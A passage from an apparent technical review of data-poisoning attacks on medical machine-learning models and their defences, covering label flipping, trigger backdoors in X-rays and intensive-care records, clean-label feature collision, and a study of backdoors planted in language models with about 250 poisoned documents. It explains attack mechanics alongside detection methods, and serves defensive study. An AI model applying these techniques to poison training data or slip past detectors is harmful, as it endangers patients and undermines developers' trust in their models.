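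Their defence, TRIM, starts from a training set of $N$ records and assumes that $n$ of them are genuine. It picks $n$ records at random and fits a model to them. It then calculates the model's error on all $N$ records, keeps the $n$ with the smallest errors and fits the model again. It repeats these two steps until the error stops changing. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the aim is to find the model $\theta$ and the set of records $I$ that together give

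$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in I}\bigl(f(x_i,\theta)-y_i\bigr)^2,\qquad |I|=n$$

where $f(x_i,\theta)$ is the predicted dose for patient $i$ and $y_i$ is the dose on record. In all their tests on two kinds of linear model, TRIM kept the average squared error within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data, or below it.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. If the attacker adds $\alpha$ false records for every genuine one, and $\alpha$ is below 1, the best solution to this problem has an average squared error of at most $1+\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss on clean data. With one false record for every five genuine ones, that is 1.25 times. However, TRIM may not find the best solution. The limit also covers only a share $1-\alpha$ of the genuine records. In this example, the remaining fifth could all come from one group of patients and have very large errors.

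TRIM requires an estimate of how many records are false, which a hospital doesn't know. If the estimate is too low, false records stay in the training data, and if it is too high, genuine ones are removed. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) introduces iTrim to estimate the number. iTrim runs TRIM with a series of assumed shares of false records, six values from 0 to 14% in the paper's experiments, and measures the training error each time. As long as false records remain, each larger share removes more of them and the error drops steeply. Once they are gone, the error drops only slightly. iTrim chooses the first share at which the error has fallen by less than a small threshold since the previous one.

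The 59 contributors to the public warfarin dataset each supplied 1.7% of the data on average, so Müller and colleagues tested an attacker who adds 2%. This attacker takes records of patients with very high or very low doses, leaves the patient details unchanged and moves each dose to the opposite end of the permitted range. The median error across seven models rose from 8.49 to 11.07. The worst-affected model's error rose by 32% according to the paper's results table, or 31% according to its text. The number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the right one fell by about a fifth. With the iTrim defence, no model's error was more than 3% above its value without the attack, and the median error was almost back to its original value.

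These flipped doses were easy to defend against. Even without trimming, Huber regression, an older method that gives less weight to large errors, saw its error rise only from 8.40 to 8.46. The same method failed badly in the 2018 study, sometimes doing worse than no defence, because the attacker had chosen false records that looked much like genuine ones.

Trimming also depends on false records contradicting genuine ones. Müller and colleagues tried an earlier attack that placed false records in corners of the data where real patients are rare. A neural network fitted both kinds of record, and its squared error hardly changed (0.055 instead of 0.051) even with 10% false records. They counted the attack as a failure because it was meant to ruin predictions for everyone, but the same result would be closer to success for an attacker who wants to harm one small group. If someone raised the recorded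 doses of most patients with a particular gene variant, a model could learn that such patients need more warfarin, and the altered records would show small errors.

Trimming the examples with the highest loss can remove correct pneumonia labels before flipped ones. If half of the positive labels in a subgroup have been flipped to negative, the model's estimated probability of pneumonia for those patients may fall to 0.45. A flipped label then has a loss of $-\log 0.55$, or 0.60, while a correct positive label has a loss of $-\log 0.45$, or 0.80.

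### Comparing annotators, dates and sites

The fourth check needs no model. It counts the positive labels from each annotator, site and month, and flags counts that chance can't explain.

Flips that don't stand out when positive labels are counted by annotator may stand out when they are counted by patient subgroup. In the earlier example of 10,000 X-rays, a quarter are positive, in the subgroup as elsewhere, and someone flips 75 of the 150 positive labels in a subgroup of 600 patients. If ten annotators each labelled 1,000 images, each should have about 250 positives, with a standard deviation of about 14. If one annotator labelled the whole subgroup and made the flips, that person would have about 175, which is far outside the range of chance. If instead each annotator labelled a tenth of the subgroup and someone changed the labels afterwards, each annotator's count would fall by only seven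 or eight, which would not look unusual. The subgroup's count would still fall from 150 to 75, a drop far larger than its standard deviation of about 11.

It is hard to know what the count should have been, because rates also differ for reasons other than tampering, as they did very widely between the hospitals that Zech and colleagues compared. Each site is therefore best compared with its own past, and each winter with earlier winters. This works if the flipping began partway through the records, for example with a new annotator or a new version of the labelling software. If the subgroup's labels were false from the start, the low rate may be mistaken for better health in that group. The check also uses only totals, so it misses flips in opposite directions that cancel out, and it needs a reliable record of who set each label and when.

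### Reading images a second time

A hospital can also ask another radiologist to reread some of the images without seeing the existing labels. The number of images needed depends mostly on which ones the hospital chooses.

In the example, 75 of 10,000 labels are flipped. A random sample of 400 images contains at least one of them with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.0075)^{400}\approx 0.95$$

The sample contains only about three flips. If two honest readers differ on 8% of images, the second reader will also disagree with about 32 of the other labels. The auditor therefore sees about 35 disagreements instead of the 32 expected without flips, and chance alone shifts that count by about five. Even an auditor who knew the 8% exactly would need about 6,000 images reread before the flips raised the total by two standard deviations.

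Sampling within the subgroup is far more efficient. Of its 525 negative labels, 450 are true and 75 are flips, so a sample of 100 contains about 14 flips. If the second reader catches all of them and disagrees with 8% of the other labels, the audit finds about 21 disagreements, compared with 8 if there were no flips. Chance would rarely produce that many. The 8% rate is realistic for images labelled "no finding", as the table of chest X-ray labels above suggests, but 17% would be closer for patients with other lung diseases. At that rate, the audit would find about 28 disagreements instead of 17, a smaller but still noticeable gap.

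An auditor doesn't usually know which subgroup to suspect. Checking 100 negative labels from each of the 17 sex and age groups that Kulkarni and colleagues attacked would take at most 1,700 readings. If the auditor raises an alarm when any group has 17 or more disagreements, and ordinary disagreement is 8% in every group, about 4% of audits would produce a false alarm. The flips in the example would trigger the alarm nearly nine times in ten. This check only works for groups that someone has defined. A high count also doesn't show that anyone flipped the labels deliberately, because labelling software that misreads one clinic's style of report would produce the same result.

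### Letting a model choose what to re-read

Doctors' time is limited, so researchers have used models to decide which images deserve a second look. Bernhardt and colleagues train a model on the noisy labels and rank each image by

$$\text{score}=-\log p(\text{given label})\;-\;H(p)$$

The first part is large when the model assigns the given label a low probability. The second, the entropy $H(p)$, is large when the model is uncertain. Subtracting it moves ambiguous images down the list, because they need several readers to settle. Readers then work down the list, labelling each image until one answer has a majority. For the chest X-rays, the researchers dropped the entropy term because it made little difference.

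They simulated the re-reading, with the radiologists' later labels as the truth. Selection by an ordinary network needed about a third as many new labels as random selection to raise the X-ray dataset from about 87% to 90% correct, which meant repairing only about a fifth of the wrong labels. Networks first trained on the images without labels did better, and in the best case the method corrected labels four times as effectively as random selection.

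The work on surgical videos takes a similar approach. It trained a group of models on the noisy labels and selected the 24,997 frames with the largest model errors as candidates for correction by hand. In both projects a person decides whether the label is wrong. This is much safer than trimming, which would discard a rare but genuine case.

However, the ranking has the same weakness as trimming. In the half-flipped subgroup, a correct positive label scores higher than a flipped one, so readers would see the correct ones first. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn consistent errors, some of which may then go undetected. The only flips in their X-ray data were random across the ambiguous category, so the experiment doesn't test an attack on a subgroup. They recommend cleaning the evaluation labels before the training labels. In one of their tests on photographs, wrong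 evaluation labels made the worse of two models look better, with 46.5% accuracy against the other's 45.9%, when their true accuracies were 65.8% and 69.9%.

### Guarantees that hold without finding the flips

An attacker who knows which check a hospital uses may be able to get round it. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that doesn't require anyone to work out which labels are flipped or why. With each prediction, it gives a number $r$ and a proof that changing any $r$ training labels would not have changed that prediction.

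The proof relies on adding noise deliberately. Imagine training a model many times, each time flipping every label at random with probability $q$, and letting all the models vote on a patient. If a share $p$ of them agrees, the result is safe against

$$r\le\frac{\log\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)}{2(1-2q)\log\bigl(\tfrac{q}{1-q}\bigr)}$$

flips. With $q=0.3$ and 99% agreement, that is four. The method doesn't actually train all these models, because for a simple linear classifier a formula can bound the vote. On a set of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, 23 well-chosen flips were enough to change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions, each picture being attacked separately. With the guarantee, 81.3% of the test pictures were certain to stay correct. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training photographs, half of the test images had a guarantee against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels.

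Another method splits the training set into separate parts without looking at the labels, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote, so a flipped label can affect only one model. If 80 of 100 models predict pneumonia and 20 predict healthy, 29 flips can't reverse the result. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by calculating how many flips each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to change its vote. On CIFAR-10, the median guarantee for correctly classified images was 219 flips with ten models and 173 with a thousand. For a single model trained on all the data, some predictions were safe against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. These calculations are exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones.

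The medical evidence comes from Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. At every training step, they calculate the lowest and highest value each weight could reach if an attacker changed up to a given number of labels in that batch. After the last step, they calculate the guaranteed accuracy, which is the worst that any weights within those ranges allow. To test this, they trained a model to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans without any drusen (deposits under the retina), then retrained its final part with drusen scans added, using batches of 6,000 scans, half of them with drusen. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch could be false, or 20% of the batch's drusen scans.

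That figure is not a share of the whole dataset, and it holds only if the original model is free of tampering. The method also usually needs larger batches or shorter training than normal to produce a useful result. The guarantee is conservative because it assumes that every weight takes its worst value at once, which no real attack could achieve.

All of these guarantees compare a model with the one that would have been trained without the attack. That model's labels would still include honest errors, so a guaranteed prediction can be wrong. The guarantees are also likely to be weakest for the patients whom a targeted attack would harm, because predictions for a small subgroup depend on few training labels and a few flips can change them. Splitting the data makes this worse. In the example, dividing the subgroup's 150 positive cases among 100 models would leave each model with one or two.

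## What does a model learn from altered images and patient records?

Correct labels don't protect a model if someone has altered the images or records. Random corruption weakens the link between a disease and its signs in the training data. A trigger added to the data teaches the model to rely on a false sign. In a clean-label attack, small changes make the network treat one image like another, so it learns the wrong answer even though the label is correct.

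### Blurring the signs of disease

Suppose 30% of patients have an opacity on their chest X-ray, and 80% of these patients have pneumonia, compared with 10% of the others. Overall, 31% of patients have the disease. An attacker picks a random share $r$ of the X-rays and shuffles them among the patients they came from, leaving every patient's label in place. A shuffled X-ray gives no information about its new owner, whose chance of pneumonia is simply the overall rate $\pi$. If $p$ is the correct estimate for a given kind of image, the model learns

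$$q=(1-r)\,p+r\,\pi$$

Shuffling a fifth of the X-rays lowers the model's estimate for patients with an opacity from 0.80 to 0.70 and raises it for the others from 0.10 to 0.14. At a decision threshold of 0.5, the model's decisions don't change until the attacker has shuffled about 61% of the X-rays. Flipping 38% of the positive labels to negative, or only 12% of all labels, would also push the estimate for patients with an opacity below the threshold. Shuffling is therefore an inefficient way to make a model miss disease, although it does more harm when the dataset is small and the model needs every good example.

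Corrupting laboratory values has much the same effect. If an attacker adds random errors to the same value in every record, a linear model that uses only this value gives it less weight. When the errors vary as much as the true values do, the weight falls by half. A model that also uses other values can partly compensate. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, for example, both fall in anaemia, so the model can still use one if the other is corrupted. An altered preprocessing script could add such errors to every record at once.

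An attacker can do more damage by designing the false data. Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues demonstrated this early on in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2015), using six learning algorithms and five healthcare datasets. They added generated records to the training set, either to cause errors of any kind or to make the model choose a particular class more often. The attack could work when the attacker had only statistics about the training data and, in some cases, no access to the data at all, though less effectively. As a countermeasure, they monitored several measures of accuracy for unusual changes. This can reveal attacks that reduce accuracy, but it would miss most backdoors.

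### Planting a false sign

To make a model miss pneumonia in chosen patients, an attacker can add a trigger to some pneumonia images in the training data and relabel them "no finding". These images still show the disease, and only the trigger distinguishes them from other pneumonia images, so the model learns to output "no finding" when the trigger is present, despite the signs of disease.

A simple model shows why this takes so few images. Let $k$ be 1 if an image contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let $v$ be the weight that the model gives to the trigger. The other features have weights $w$, and the model computes

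$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+v\,k$$

If the loss has no class weights, each training image pushes $v$ up or down in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=(p-y)\,k$$

For an image without the trigger, $k$ is 0 and the push is 0, so clean images don't correct the false weight, however many the dataset contains. The weight also doesn't affect the estimates for clean images, which is why the model can pass an ordinary accuracy test. In a deep network, the weights contribute to many features, so clean images do have some influence on them, and the formula is only a guide.

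It also explains why attackers usually change the labels as well. A pneumonia image with an estimate of 0.9 that is falsely labeled negative pushes $v$ with a strength of 0.9. If the attacker instead adds the trigger to a healthy image with an estimate of 0.01 and keeps its correct label, the strength is 0.01. The model already classifies that image correctly, so training on it barely teaches the model to use the trigger.

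### Images with correct labels

This obstacle makes clean-label backdoors harder but not impossible. According to *Checkerboard* (2026), earlier clean-label attacks with a fixed trigger were much less effective when they altered only a few images. Its own trigger succeeded in up to 95.7% of attacks with 20 altered images among the 50,000 everyday photographs in CIFAR-10. No pixel changed by more than 10 of its 255 brightness levels.

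Another kind of clean-label attack, which Zhao and colleagues describe as feature collision, needs no trigger. A network bases its decision on an image's representation, the same list of numbers that the neighbour check compares. Two images that look different to a person can have nearly the same representation. Suppose an attacker wants the model to misclassify a particular X-ray that shows pneumonia. The attacker slightly changes a normal X-ray so that its representation is close to that of the target X-ray.

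The altered image $x$ has to satisfy two aims. It should be close to the target $x_t$ in representation and close to the normal original $x_0$ in appearance. With $\phi$ for the network's representation, the attacker looks for the image that gives the smallest value of

$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-x_0\rVert^2$$

The first term measures the distance between the two representations, and the second measures how much the pixels differ from the original image. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between them. It has to be large enough to limit the risk of visible damage to the image, but too large a value may leave the image's representation too far from the target's.

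The altered X-ray goes into the training set with the label "no finding", which is correct for the patient it came from. The model learns to classify images with this representation as normal. The target has nearly the same representation, so the model is likely to classify it as normal too. Having a second radiologist re-read the images can expose flipped labels, but it would not detect this attack because the radiologist would agree with the altered X-ray's label.

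The attack has practical limits. The attacker needs the target image in advance, and a new X-ray of the same patient would differ in position and exposure. The attacker also has to know roughly how the network represents images. This is easiest when a hospital starts with publicly available weights and retrains only the last layer, because the representation doesn't change. If training changes the whole network, the two images may no longer be close together in that representation.

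### Images can hide changes that records can't

Small changes across an image can go unnoticed because a single pixel means little to a clinician and neighbouring pixels vary with exposure, noise and compression. Each entry in a patient record, however, has a meaning and a unit, and has to agree with other entries. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (Joe, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) contrasts height with blood pressure: an adult's height should stay the same throughout a stay in intensive care, while blood pressure can vary from hour to hour. The kind of random noise that attackers add to images would make the patient's recorded height rise and fall.

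Some entries are categories, such as a score for how a patient's eyes respond, and an altered entry must still be a valid one. Many entries are missing. In the data that Joe and colleagues used, 57% of the hourly values were missing, so a record with far fewer gaps would look odd even if all its numbers were reasonable.

An attacker can meet all these conditions for each entry separately and still change how entries are related. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) describe such an attack on two yes-or-no features in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*. For example, among 1,000 patients, 300 might take a certain drug and 300 might have a kidney problem. If the two are unrelated, about 90 patients have both. The attacker adds a kidney problem to the records of 60 patients who take the drug and deletes it from the records of 60 who don't. The totals are still 300 and 300, but now half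 of the patients on the drug have a kidney problem, compared with 21% of the others. The correlation rises from 0 to 0.29, although a review of each column by itself would find nothing unusual.

Mohus and colleagues tested the idea on image generators trained on photographs of faces and on recipes, not on medical data. The generated pictures had the altered associations, with no noticeable loss of quality. They note that developers use generated data in place of sensitive records, including in medical imaging, so false associations could pass from a generator into a diagnostic model. It is unclear whether this would work as well with real patient records, where a clinician may know that a drug doesn't harm the kidneys.

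### Backdoors in intensive care records

Joe and colleagues describe their 2021 work as the first backdoor attack on electronic health records. They used a public benchmark of 21,139 intensive care patients, with 17 measurements for each over the first 48 hours, to train models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They added a pattern of small changes to a random 1 to 5% of the training records and relabelled survivors as deaths. The changes followed the normal course of each measurement over time, and missing values stayed missing.

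The researchers trained logistic regression, a simple neural network and an LSTM (a network designed for sequences), repeating each experiment five times. With the strongest pattern, the models classified 97% to 100% of surviving patients whose records contained it as likely to die. Performance on unaltered records stayed about the same. The reverse attack, which makes a model miss patients at risk of death, worked about as well. The LSTM was harder to attack, perhaps because it relies mostly on the last few hours of data and so ignores much of the pattern.

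The evidence that nobody would notice the changes is weaker. Joe and colleagues compared plots of clean and altered records by eye and reported no test with clinicians. Their method also generates the changes to each of the 17 measurements separately, so related measurements, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, may not stay consistent with each other.

A follow-up study, *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022), used a specific pattern of missing values as the trigger and left the measured values largely unchanged. The researchers created the pattern by deleting some entries and filling in others. Models for patient records often receive a table showing which values staff measured and which ones the software filled in. This helps the model because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them.

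The models learned this pattern much more easily than small changes in the values. For the simplest of the four models, altering 0.4% of the training records gave a 98% success rate, while the earlier method needed 3%. The researchers think this is because the pattern is the same in every altered record, whereas the effect of added noise depends on the original value. They also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes. On records with the trigger, models trained on data with 2% or more altered records scored below 0.115, the score for random guessing on this test set.

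The researchers also tried to limit the attack to patients weighing more than 80 kg. When they altered only those patients' records, the trigger affected lighter patients too. The attack became more selective when the training data also included records of lighter patients with the trigger and correct labels. Flipping labels in one group similarly affects predictions for other groups.

The new attack is less effective against a model that doesn't receive the table of gaps, but leaving the table out could lower the model's accuracy for everyone, so it isn't an obvious choice for a hospital. The researchers measured mathematically how similar the false patterns were to real ones but, as before, nobody asked clinicians to look for the altered records.

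### Backdoors in medical images

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, planted a backdoor in a pneumonia classifier to test ways of detecting it. The training set has 4,708 chest X-rays, each reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. Tamang added a small bright square to some of the pneumonia images, relabelled them as normal, and trained a compact network five times for each setting.

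| Share of images altered | Pneumonia images with the trigger classified as normal | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9% | 86.6% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 86.9% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 86.2% |
| 10% | 100% | 75.6% |

One per cent is about 47 images. The accuracy in the last row is uncertain because it varied between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The images also differ greatly from clinical X-rays. They are so small that a radiologist could hardly read them, and a square of a few pixels covers a much larger part of the image than it would at full resolution. The experiment shows how readily a network learns a clear mark, but not how many full-size X-rays an attacker would have to alter.

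*Birds look like cars* (2025) tested a backdoor attack on a network that explains its decisions by pointing to typical parts of images, which might make a backdoor easier to spot. The test images were photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones. Adding a trigger changed the prediction for about 85% of images, even though there were four triggers and each could appear in any corner. Accuracy on images without a trigger fell by up to five percentage points. The attacker fine-tunes the model and so has more control than someone who can only alter training images.

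Backdoors can affect more than a choice between two diagnoses. Tamang describes earlier work by Feng and colleagues, who hid triggers in the frequency content of images and tested them on skin lesions, on outlining kidney tumours and on finding faults in endoscopy images. They also measured whether their triggers got past existing defences.

### Is it worse to corrupt features or labels?

*Defending the Defender* (Sheikh, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that Shanthini and colleagues compared feature noise with label noise on three medical datasets and found label noise more harmful. The paper's one-sentence summary of the study doesn't give the noise rates or the size of the difference, so readers can't tell from it whether the comparison was fair.

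In the pneumonia example, the comparison between kinds of corruption depends heavily on what "equal rates" means. Before any tampering, the model's estimates for patients with and without an opacity differ by 70 percentage points. The table gives the gap a model would learn from unlimited data after each kind of corruption at a 20% rate.

| What happens to a random 20% of patients | Gap between the two estimates |
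|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 points |
| Shuffle their images | 56 points |
| Shuffle their labels | 56 points |
| Reverse their labels | 42 points |
| Reverse the finding, so that an opacity becomes no opacity and the other way round | 37 points |

Shuffling images and shuffling labels are equally harmful, since both break the same pairs of image and label. Reversing labels does more damage than shuffling images, but only because a reversed label is always wrong, while a shuffled image sometimes gets a correct label by chance. A study that compares flipped labels with randomly disturbed features would find labels more important, partly because of how it altered each of them.

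There is still good reason to expect label noise to be worse than feature noise in practice. A patient has many features but only one label for pneumonia, and most kinds of feature noise damage only some of the features. The model can rely on the rest, as with haemoglobin and haematocrit. This reasoning applies to random noise but not to triggers, which can control a model's output while barely changing the other features.

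### Do a few hundred altered examples always suffice?

Abtahi and colleagues say that 100 to 500 altered samples are enough for an attack, whatever the size of the dataset, with success rates typically of 60% or more. If so, a hospital can't protect itself by collecting more data. For the networks used in radiology and pathology, they put the number at about 200 to 400 images, whether the training set has 10,000 images or a million.

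The imaging figures are thinly sourced. Their table lists the data for these networks as variants of CIFAR and ImageNet and "some medical imaging datasets", without separating the results. For vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, it gives a range of 200 to 400 images and cites a 2018 paper, which predates them. It also refers to a supplement for more references. Elsewhere, Abtahi and colleagues write that small, specialised datasets of 10,000 to 50,000 images "amplify vulnerability", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that size doesn't matter.

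Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In each training set, the researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

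The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents were enough even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which reduced the documents' share of the training text from 0.0035% to 0.00016%. For two of the model sizes, the researchers also halved and doubled the amount of clean text, which separates the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share. When they later fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

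This is good evidence for the kind of attack they tested. The result also agrees with the simple trigger formula, in which clean examples don't reduce the trigger's weight. But Souly and colleagues used no medical images or patient records, and they say that more complex behaviours might require more poisoned examples. Their work also doesn't confirm the older language-model studies that Abtahi and colleagues cite, one by Wan and colleagues and one by Rando and Tramèr. Souly and colleagues write that neither study looked at how the attack's success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data.

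The experiments on medical data and general benchmarks give very different numbers:

| Source | Data | Altered examples | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe and colleagues, pattern of gaps | Intensive care records | At most about 85 | 0.4% | 98% |
| Joe and colleagues, earlier method | Intensive care records | At most about 630 | 3% | 98% |
| Tamang | Small chest X-rays | About 47 | 1% | 98.9% |
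| Tamang | Everyday photographs | 500 | 1% | 91.7% |
| *Checkerboard* | Everyday photographs | 20 | 0.04% | Up to 95.7% |

(The numbers for patient records are upper limits, calculated as if all 21,139 patients in the benchmark were in the training set.)

An attack can therefore work with fewer than 100 altered examples, or fall short of a high success rate with 500. On the same task, one trigger needed about seven times as many records as another. Tamang's 47 X-rays worked better than 500 photographs, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to say why. None of these experiments kept the number of altered examples fixed while changing the size of the dataset, so they can't show whether Souly and colleagues' result holds for medical data.

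The share of records altered affects how well an attack stays hidden. In the intensive care data, only 13.5% of the training patients died, so altering 5% of all records, all from patients who died, means altering 37% of those cases. Joe and colleagues found that models trained on such data got noticeably worse at recognising ordinary patients at risk of death. With 2% of records altered, the drop was small. More data can help the attacker in this respect, because the same number of altered records would be less conspicuous in a larger dataset.

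The share also matters when clean data contain the trigger, and in this case collecting more data does protect the model. Suppose one pneumonia X-ray in 1,000 already has the mark an attacker wants to use, and the attacker adds 250 marked pneumonia images labeled "no finding". If the dataset has 10,000 ordinary pneumonia images, ten of them have the mark and a correct label. A model that learns the average will estimate the probability of pneumonia in marked pneumonia images as $10/260$, or 0.04. If the dataset has a million ordinary pneumonia images, 1,000 of them have the mark and a correct label, and the estimate is $1{,}000/1{,}250$, or 0.80.

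This weakens the scenario in which 250 to 300 altered images among a million make a model miss pneumonia in one demographic group. If the signs of group membership serve as the trigger, many unaltered images also contain it. In a dataset where a quarter of the images show pneumonia, a group that makes up 6% of patients would have 15,000 positive images. Relabelling 250 of them would lower the model's pneumonia estimates for that group by less than 2%. If only 1.2% of images show pneumonia, as in the collection behind the 2017 classifier, the group would have 720 positive images. Relabelling 250 would then lower an estimate of 0.90 to 0.59, which is serious but still above a threshold of 0.5. An artificial trigger could work with far fewer altered images, but only on X-rays that contain it.

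## How can altered images and records be found?

A few hundred altered X-rays can leave a model's accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged, so a hospital has to examine the training data. It can compare files and apply rules before training. Other checks need a network that has already trained on the suspect data, because altered images often stand out only in the numbers the network computes from them.

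### Comparing the training copy with the archive

The original X-ray usually stays in the hospital's picture archive after a data engineer exports a copy for training. An auditor can fetch the original, run a trusted version of the preprocessing script on it, and subtract the result from the training copy. The difference should be zero everywhere, but a trigger in one corner would leave a small patch of nonzero values. If the two files should be identical, comparing their hashes (short fingerprints of a file) is faster.

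Unaltered copies produce no mismatches, so even one mismatch is evidence of alteration. If 250 images in a million were altered, a random sample would need about 12,000 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Since a computer does the comparing, there is little reason not to check every image.

If a script mirrors images at random or compresses them, the auditor has to repeat the same random choices or tolerate small differences. A tolerance of ten brightness levels would let through every image altered in the *Checkerboard* experiments. The comparison also can't reveal changes made before the export, whether at the X-ray machine or in the archive. An archive that accepts connections without authentication is therefore a poor reference unless the hospital has an older backup.

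### Rules for patient records

Rules can also detect impossible or implausible values in patient records. A range rule rejects a body temperature of 60 °C. A unit rule catches a glucose value of 90 in a column of millimoles per litre, because 90 is normal in milligrams per decilitre but far too high in millimoles per litre. A timing rule rejects a laboratory result that is older than its blood sample. Other rules compare values with each other. For example, diastolic blood pressure can't exceed systolic, and an adult can't lose ten centimetres of height overnight. These comparisons might catch some of the changes made by the 2021 backdoor in intensive care records, which altered each measurement separately. However, the changes were small, so many altered pairs would still pass.

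A rule that looks at one value at a time can't detect a change in how two values are related. Mohus and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no features. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the shares of patients with each combination of a drug and a kidney problem. The attacker moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the patients:

| | No kidney problem | Kidney problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | $a+\varepsilon$ | $b-\varepsilon$ | $a+b$ |
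| Drug | $c-\varepsilon$ | $d+\varepsilon$ | $c+d$ |

The $\varepsilon$ cancels out of every total, including those of the columns. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, $\varepsilon$ was 0.06.

To catch this, an auditor has to count pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features. The 17 measurements in the intensive care data form 136 pairs, while 1,000 diagnosis codes form 499,500. Mohus and colleagues consider such a check infeasible in practice, partly because the attacker can choose features that nobody has labelled. Their argument is convincing for images. For records in a table, a computer can easily count half a million pairs, but it is harder to know what the counts should be, because drugs and diseases are also correlated in unaltered records, since doctors prescribe drugs for diseases.

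A trusted earlier extract from the same hospital can serve as the reference. If it also covered 1,000 patients, the correlation in the example would differ from its earlier value by more than six standard deviations, which would stand out even among half a million pairs. A new treatment guideline could produce an equally large change, so someone still has to find out why the correlation changed.

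### Searching for duplicates and outliers

Some attackers add altered copies and leave the originals in place. For their experiments in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) added triggers to copies of digit images and put the copies in the dataset with new labels. A search for near-duplicates with different labels could expose such an attack. It would miss the altered images in Tamang's chest X-ray experiment because they replaced the originals. Legitimate near-duplicates are also common in hospitals because patients have repeat X-rays.

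Altered images are easier to find by comparing the numbers a trained network computes from them than by comparing raw pixels. Chen and colleagues altered 10% of the digits in a dataset and had a program sort the images into two groups. Using raw pixels, the program classified 58.6% of the images correctly as altered or clean, while calling every image clean would have scored about 90%. Using the network's numbers, it scored 99.97%. Clean images differ from each other in many ways unrelated to the label, but training amplifies the features that help the network predict a label, including the trigger.

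### Activation clustering

A network may classify both a healthy X-ray and a pneumonia X-ray with a trigger as "no finding", but it uses different features for each. Activation clustering tests for this difference. Suppose ten X-rays are labeled "no finding". Eight are healthy, two show pneumonia and a trigger, and the network represents each X-ray by two numbers.

| X-rays | Network's numbers | Distance from the average in the main direction | Spectral score |
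|---|---|---|---|
| 2 healthy | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| 2 healthy | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| 2 healthy | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 healthy | (0, −1) | −2 | 4 |
| 2 altered | (0, 5) | 4 | 16 |

The last two columns belong to the next method. The program picks two centres, assigns each X-ray to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its X-rays, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Here the centres settle at (0, 0) and (0, 5), and the altered X-rays form their own group. In practice, the program takes the activations (the network's internal numbers) from the last hidden layer, compresses them to about ten per image, and groups the images under each label separately.

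The program always produces two groups, even when nobody has altered anything, so it needs a test for whether the smaller one is suspicious. Chen and colleagues tried three. The first checks the group's size, because altered images usually form a small group, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. The second measures how clearly the groups separate, but some clean classes scored higher than some altered ones. The third, which worked best, retrains the network without the suspect group and then uses it to classify those images. A network that has never trained on the altered X-rays should classify them as pneumonia.

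This last test gave the right answer for every class tried, but it required a second training run. It would be less reliable in a hospital, because an X-ray that software had mislabelled by mistake as "no finding" would also be classified as pneumonia, and poisoned clean-label images would probably pass because their labels are right.

Tamang used the size test on small chest X-rays and flagged the smaller group if it made up at most 35% of its class. This caught between 99.5% and 99.8% of altered images on average, depending on how many there were, and raised no false alarms in five runs on clean data. On everyday photographs with 10% of the images altered, it flagged nothing, although the trigger worked 97.2% of the time. If the attacker alters a share $p$ of the dataset and the target class originally had a share $q$, altered images make up $p/(q+p)$ of that class. With ten equal classes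 and $p=0.1$, this share is half, so the smaller group was probably too large to be flagged. For the X-rays, the share was 28%. Raising the limit would cause more false alarms. Even at 35%, the test would wrongly flag the clean classes that split 70 to 30 in Chen and colleagues' tests.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image a score instead of sorting images into groups. For each label, their program calculates the average representation $\bar a$ and finds the direction $v$ in which the images vary most. An image with representation $a_i$ then gets the score

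$$s_i=\bigl((a_i-\bar a)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

In the table, the average is (0, 1) and the main direction is vertical, so the altered X-rays get the highest scores. The program removes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker may have altered, and trains the network again from scratch. In the example, it removes both altered X-rays and one healthy one.

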